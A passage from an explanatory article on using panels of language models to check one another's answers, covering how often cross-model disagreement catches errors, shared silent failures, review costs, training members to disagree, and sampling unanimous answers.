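| o1 pro, checked by DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 81% | 5% |

Agreement was only slightly reassuring for a user of R1, reducing the error rate from 7.5% to 5.1%, but it reduced the rate for a user of o1 pro from 21.2% to 5.1%. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the models may agree mainly on simple questions, which would make agreement a poor guide on complex ones.

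Disagreement can miss many of a panel's errors even when the panel is highly accurate on a test. The most common answer from Liu's panel of four models was wrong on 2.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 1.4% of the problems, so disagreement flagged only about half of the panel's errors. On the harder MATH-500, the figures were 4.4% and 0.4%, so disagreement flagged about 90% of the errors. On OlympiadBench, they were 26.6% and 4.0%, and disagreement flagged about 85%.

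Liu's results on multiple-choice tests need more caution. The panel scored only 36.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, one of the panel's members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 63% by itself on 48 GPQA questions. The gap suggests a problem with how the panel's answers were read or marked. If the same problem affected MMLU-Pro, some of the answers counted there as shared errors may have been correct.

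### Comparison with a model's own confidence

A monitor with only one model can ask it the same question many times and flag the question if the answers vary. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered each GPQA question 50 times. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases. Flagging the other 23% of cases would catch about 29% of the errors, little better than flagging the same number at random.

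The method worked better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. The same rule would flag 41% of cases and catch about 61% of the errors. Errors are hardest to catch this way when a model makes them consistently.

Asking a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. In a small comparison on 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Opus 4.7 on six questions and as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten.

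Researchers often compare warning signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For a flag that is either on or off, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it does not flag. In the medical test, disagreement with o1 pro has an AUROC of 0.64 for detecting R1's errors, while disagreement with R1 has an AUROC of 0.89 for detecting o1 pro's errors.

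Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared several warning signs on general knowledge (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The simplest was whether a second model gave a different answer. Another was the second model's "surprise", meaning how low a probability it assigned to the first model's answer. This takes less computation because the second model only has to read an answer, not write one. For comparison, they measured how much the meaning varied among ten answers from the first model.

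| Warning sign | MMLU | TriviaQA, with source text | TriviaQA, without it | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model answers differently | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Second model's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Variation among ten answers | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

A different answer from the second model was the best sign of an error on three of the four tests. But these averages cover pairs in which the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first, so part of the advantage came from using a better model. In some of the GSM8K pairs, a model that was right 90% of the time checked one that was right 24% or 37% of the time.

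The surprise measure scored 0.42, worse than chance, when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. The two models were almost equally accurate. Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.847 on the same questions. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share.

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models of similar size. The combined score measured how far the first model's answers differed in meaning from the panel's. On average, it had a higher AUROC than the single-model score on every task tested, with gains of up to 0.15.

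The difference was largest among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, where the panel disagreed significantly more with wrong answers than with right ones. Hamidieh and colleagues also measured accuracy after withholding the most doubtful fifth of answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% when the combined score selected the answers to withhold and 66.2% when the single-model score did. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the combined score did slightly worse, at 73.0% against 75.0%. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so its errors may have affected all these figures.

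Disagreement also helped identify incorrect database queries. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) compared one model's consistency with a score that combined signals from two providers' models. The combined score scored 0.822 at separating correct queries from incorrect ones, against 0.675 for consistency. With a target error rate of 30%, a combination of signals was used to select 27% of the questions to answer, and 24% of those answers were wrong. No consistency threshold selected a set of answers that was reliable enough.

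### What four models missed in company reports

Unlike benchmarks, the tasks people usually deploy panels on have no answer key. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search extracts from 15,600 annual reports by US companies. They looked for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. The models disagreed on 1,736 reports, or 11%. Two other models then read a sample of 420 reports in full, and Gun decided the cases where those two disagreed.

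When all four models found a limit, they were right on 138 of 140 sampled reports. When all four found none, Gun estimates that they were wrong about 5% of the time (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%). All four missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that contained one. When the sample is weighted to represent all eligible reports, these misses, which produced no disagreement, make up 3.7% of the total, so disagreement flagged roughly three quarters of the reports on which any model was wrong.

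The estimate depends on what counts as a limit. Under a narrower definition that includes only tests the borrower must meet at regular dates, about 1% of the unanimous negative answers were wrong. All 16 misses in the main sample came from rules the models shared, such as which passages they received.

A change to one of these rules shows that the rate of agreement is a poor measure of errors. At first, Gun counted only limits found in the main report. When Gun also counted limits in attached loan contracts, 310 reports changed from a unanimous "no" to a unanimous "yes", and 98 of the 100 that Gun sampled from these did contain a limit. The overall rate of unanimity barely changed, from 89.2% to 88.9%. Before the change, a person who reviewed only disagreements would have seen none of those 310 reports.

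Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a test in which three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. Agreement between pairs of models was 0.755 to 0.781 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' agreement with labels settled by human raters was 0.524 to 0.597.

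### What it costs to review the flags

The more flags a person must check to find one error, the more work an alarm creates. The next table compares three rules for accepting the majority's answer, using Kohli's results for votes of different sizes. It assumes that the reviewer always finds the right answer.

| Votes needed to accept | Items to review | Majority errors found | Accepted answers wrong | Reviews per error found |
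|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 681 | 251 of 280 | 29 of 319 (9%) | 2.7 |
| 8 of 9 | 503 | 213 of 280 | 67 of 497 (13%) | 2.4 |
| 7 of 9 | 344 | 157 of 280 | 123 of 656 (19%) | 2.2 |

At two minutes per item, reviewing every split vote would take about 23 hours and raise accuracy from 72% to 97%. Reviewing the whole test would take 33 hours. A reviewer with less time would find more errors by starting with the closest votes. Five-to-four votes yielded one error per 1.9 reviews, but eight-to-one votes yielded only one per 4.7. Reviewing an eight-to-one vote is therefore worthwhile only if catching an error is worth the time of at least 4.7 reviews.

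In the medical test, a user of o1 pro would have reviewed an average of 1.2 flagged answers for each error found. A user of R1 would have reviewed 5.8, because R1 was right on most of the questions where the two models disagreed.

Real reviewers may be unable to settle some items they receive. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree with each other much more on texts that also divide human readers. In studies where people's labels were relatively reliable, 13 models agreed with a human reader about 89% of the time when two other people had agreed on the text, and 66% when they had not. A flag on such a text may mean that the instructions are unclear, which a second opinion from one person would not resolve.

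Reviewing these cases can still be useful if it improves the instructions for all later items. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six models labelled 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early draft of the labelling guide. Experts labelled cases on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model used the explanations to revise the guide.

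With the revised guide, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a guide that experts had developed over six months. The revision took a few additional hours of expert time. The guides differed in which cases the experts examined and in how their judgments were added to the text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from focusing on disagreements.

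## Ways to make checkers fail differently

Reviewing split votes can't uncover an error that every member makes. Choosing or training members with different weaknesses can make such errors rarer, but some will remain. Exposing them requires information from outside the panel, such as a few correct answers or a different kind of check.

### Methods with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one pool of programmers, who tend to find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, for example in different programming languages. For each input x, let θ₁(x) be the share of programs by the first method that would fail on it, and θ₂(x) the same share for the second method. If one random program of each kind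 runs on a random input, the probability that both fail is

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the product of their failure rates. The covariance is positive when the methods struggle with the same inputs. It is negative when each method does well where the other does badly, and the programs then fail together less often than independence predicts.

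Suppose half the items in a two-label test depend on a calculation and half on the wording of a text. One method produces checkers that err on 2% of the calculations and 18% of the texts, and the other produces checkers with these rates reversed, so each checker is wrong on 10% of the test. If errors are independent within each half, two checkers made by different methods are both wrong on 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of the items, and two made by the same method are both wrong on (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64%. If errors were instead independent across the whole test, any two checkers would both be wrong on 1%.

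Negative covariance is hard to find in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that it was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with planted errors, though they call the second case rather contrived. Different methods can still help when the covariance is positive. Since 2θ₁θ₂ is never more than θ₁² + θ₂², a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the two same-method pairs.

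Language models make it easy to try many combinations. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. Combining five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Programs in different languages and by different agents shared failures, mostly because parts of the specification were hard or ambiguous.

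Taking the majority of three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the benefit depended almost entirely on which three programs were in the group. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. Judging by the published totals, the other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 inputs, more than the average single program.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of programs written by 14 language models and by human programmers (*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*). Mixed pairs could be more reliable, but the gain varied with the problem, the programming language and the models' settings.

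### Training members to disagree

Suppose every cow in a set of training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses only the background makes no mistakes on these pictures. If all the members of an ensemble learn to do this, they will all label a cow in the desert a camel, and there will be no disagreement to reveal the error. In 2022 two research groups separately proposed training members to agree on labelled examples and to differ on unlabelled ones.

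Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, call their method D-BAT. It trains one model in the usual way, then trains a second to minimise

(loss on the labelled data) + α × (agreement with the first model on the unlabelled data),

where the loss measures how badly the model fits the right labels and α sets the weight of the second term. For two labels, the agreement on one item is

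−log(p₁(A)p₂(B) + p₁(B)p₂(A)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give each label. If both models give A a probability of 90%, the sum in brackets is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives B 90% instead, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. On a picture of a cow in the desert, the second model can reduce its penalty by using the shape of the animal, which contradicts the first model's answer and still fits the labelled pictures.

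In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit always matched its label during training but was random in the test. An ordinary model got 12.3% of the test digits right, little better than guessing, while the better of two D-BAT models got 90.2%. D-BAT also raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% on Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. Accuracy barely changed on Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of object.

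The results depend on the choice of unlabelled data. When the unlabelled tissue images came from a different hospital than the test images, accuracy on Camelyon17 reached only 88.8%. If the unlabelled items are easy to tell apart from the labelled ones, the second model can keep the first model's shortcut and reverse its answers on the unlabelled items.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method whose objective does not reward such reversals. DivDis trains one neural network with several outputs, called heads. It minimises the heads' loss on the labelled data plus the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one head's answers from another's. It is zero when the answers are unrelated, and high both when two heads always agree and when one always contradicts the other.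 An optional third term stops a head from giving every unlabelled item the same label. Someone then labels a few of the items on which the heads differ most, usually 16, and keeps the head that does best on them.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds whose background always matched the type of bird during training. On the hardest group of test pictures, the chosen head was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. On Camelyon17 it scored 90.4%. DivDis did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. It scored 55.0% on the hardest group, while an earlier method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it with labels for each group.

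Both teams mainly measured the accuracy of the best model, so their results don't show how many errors an alarm would catch. Too much disagreement would make an alarm useless, because if two members disagreed on every new item, a monitor would have to review all of them.

Later methods use disagreement to recognise unfamiliar items. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads to have different biases, then treats items they disagree on as outliers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) creates its own unusual data by blurring about 30% of the training images. It trains the heads to label the clear images correctly and to disagree on the blurred ones.

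Some of this training maximises a smoother substitute for the number of disagreements, which is hard to maximise directly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that even a perfect solution for the substitutes in two earlier methods may not produce the disagreement the researchers wanted, and proposes a replacement.

### Which kinds of variety help language models

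Most people who set up a panel of language models can't retrain them, so they have to rely on existing differences between the models or change the instructions. Changing the instructions achieved little in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' answers more random left the figure between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tested how well models predict people's views, also found that making answers more random did not reliably make the errors independent.

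Using models from different companies did not help much either. The average correlation between errors was 0.39 for models from different families and 0.44 for models from the same family, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent judges, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to 5.8 independent judges, though this treats the annotators as interchangeable.

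A difference in how readily models reach a verdict mattered more in a fact-checking experiment. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims with evidence and asked whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The last column of the table counts the errors that comparing the two verdicts would miss. Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B are smaller and larger models from the same family.

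| Pair | Claims compared | Both wrong | Same wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, Gemma | 296 | 124 | 115 (39%) |
| Qwen 9B, majority of five of its own verdicts | 296 | 94 | 81 (27%) |
| Qwen 9B, Qwen 27B | 293 | 88 | 65 (22%) |
| Qwen 9B, Gemma | 294 | 88 | 62 (21%) |
| Qwen 9B, Nemotron | 293 | 94 | 57 (19%) |

Qwen 27B and Gemma come from different families but shared the most errors, because both often called the evidence insufficient when the fact-checkers had reached a verdict. One claim said that two named men had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while Qwen 27B and Gemma called the evidence insufficient.

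Kim and colleagues likewise found that models of similar size share more errors, but size only roughly predicts how a model will behave. A monitor can learn more by testing candidates on similar items with known answers and counting the errors they share. Corrada-Emmanuel trained his networks for the employment records on different people and different attributes, and their errors were nearly independent, though he notes that nothing guarantees this on another task.

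### What a different member costs

A member whose errors differ from the others' may also make more errors. The agreement equation implies that two members choosing between two labels disagree on a share e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂ of items, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and e₁₂ is the rate of silent failures. If the error rates stay the same, reducing silent failures by one percentage point increases split votes by two points. A less accurate member adds still more flags. The next table extends the example of calculations and texts with a third method, whose checkers err on 60% of the calculations and 12% of the texts.

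| Pair | Both wrong | Split vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers by the first method | 1.64% | 16.7% |
| First and second methods | 0.36% | 19.3% |
| First and third methods | 1.68% | 42.6% |

The third method is weak where the first is strong, but pairing them produces slightly more silent failures than using the first method twice, and more than twice as many flags. Littlewood and colleagues warn of this trade-off and say that developers seldom know enough about their methods to calculate it in advance.

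The fact-checking experiment was similarly disappointing. Its best combination of the two Qwen models corrected Qwen 27B's verdicts using evidence that Qwen 9B had audited. This raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186, but Qwen 9B alone also got 186 right.

Giving members different weaknesses can make a majority vote less accurate while helping a disagreement alarm catch more of its errors. Suppose 15% of the items in a two-label test are hard and fall into three equal groups. Each of three members always fails on a different pair of groups and is right on everything else, so each has an error rate of 10%. Two members are wrong on every hard item, so the majority is wrong on 15% of the test. But the vote splits on all those items, so there are no silent failures. If all three members failed on the same 10% of items, the majority would be wrong on only 10% of the test, but the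 alarm would catch none of those errors.

*Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) gives a formula that explains the majority's result:

majority error = average member error − good disagreement + bad disagreement.

Good disagreement is the share of all individual votes that differ from a correct majority, and bad disagreement is the share that differ from a wrong majority. In the example, all the disagreement is bad, so the majority's error rate is 10% − 0% + 5% = 15%.

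### Items with known answers

To look for remaining errors, a monitor can mix in items with known answers without telling the members which ones they are. In the PaLM 2 data, the whole-test alarm did not go off when it compared Mistral Large with Claude Haiku. Ten known mistakes by PaLM 2 would almost certainly have exposed Mistral Large, which recognised only 11% of such mistakes and would have had about a one in 4,000 chance of recognising more than half of the ten. But Claude Haiku, which recognised 57%, would also have recognised half or fewer about 43% of the time, so judging a borderline member takes many more items.

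When a monitor grades three independent members, known items can also show which of two mirror-image solutions is right. In the example with 1,000 items, all three members are right on 38.4% of the A items under the true solution but on 1.6% under its mirror image. Three answers of A on one known A item therefore favour the true solution by 24 to 1.

Rare failures are much harder to find this way. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues passed 200 tests with known answers but later failed on an average of 387 inputs per million. A program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests. The known items must also resemble the rest of the test, and members that saw the answers during training will seem more accurate than they are.

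A monitor can sometimes create known items without working out any answers. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence for each claim with passages about other claims, so the expected response was to decline to give a verdict. Qwen 9B still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and Qwen 27B on 21. Some of these verdicts may not have been mistakes, because 27 of Qwen 9B's 43 matched the fact-checkers' verdicts and some of the passages may have been relevant.

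### A known range for prevalence

Knowing roughly how common a label is can reveal a failure even when the checkers agree on everything. Suppose two programs read the same 1,000 scans and both label the same 30 as diseased. From their votes alone, we can't rule out that exactly those 30 scans are diseased and both programs are perfect.

Now suppose reliable records show that between 80 and 120 of the patients have the disease. Each program must have missed at least 50 of them, and its accuracy on diseased scans is at most 30/80, or 37.5%. The range reduces the number of possible totals of diseased scans from 1,001 to 41, and both programs fail a 50% requirement at every one of them, though we still can't tell which patients they missed.

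The range has to fit the people in the test. If a hospital starts screening healthy people, a range based on its earlier patients could cause a false alarm. The labels must also mean the same thing for every item, which they don't in a multiple-choice exam.

### A checker of another kind

A program that tests answers directly is unlikely to repeat a language model's mistakes. A calculator would have caught all 15 of PaLM 2's wrong answers that the three judges accepted. A partial check, such as casting out nines, can also help. This old arithmetic check compares only the remainders after division by 9, so it misses an answer that is off by a multiple of 9. If errors were spread evenly across the remainders, it would miss about one in nine and catch about 13 of the 15.

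Programs also miss some errors. In the fact-checking experiment, one procedure used a program to confirm that each quotation in the evidence appeared in its source. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Qwen 9B, which filled every role in the procedure, treated a passage about "a prank website called React 365" as evidence against the claim. The passage was about an unrelated story, but the quotation was genuine, so the program accepted it and the procedure labelled the claim refuted.

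### Reviewing a sample of unanimous answers

Reviewing a random sample of the unanimous answers can reveal some silent failures. If a share s of the unanimous answers is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when 2% are wrong, the reviewer needs 0.98ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3,

or 149 items. At two minutes per item, that takes about five hours.

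| Unanimous answers wrong | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In Kohli's panel, where 9% of the unanimous answers were wrong, a sample of about 30 would have been enough. Very low error rates need much larger samples. According to Littlewood and colleagues, safety software must handle about 4,600 test cases without a failure before engineers can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000.

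If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 149 unanimous answers, an error rate of 2% or more is unlikely, but a lower rate may still matter. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 unanimous answers would include 1,000 silent failures, and a sample of 149 would have a 22% chance of containing none of them.

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the panel on half of the silent failures would need 299 items instead of 149. Seeing the panel's reasoning could make reviewers miss more errors. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. This is a reason for reviewers to choose their own answer before they look at the panel's.
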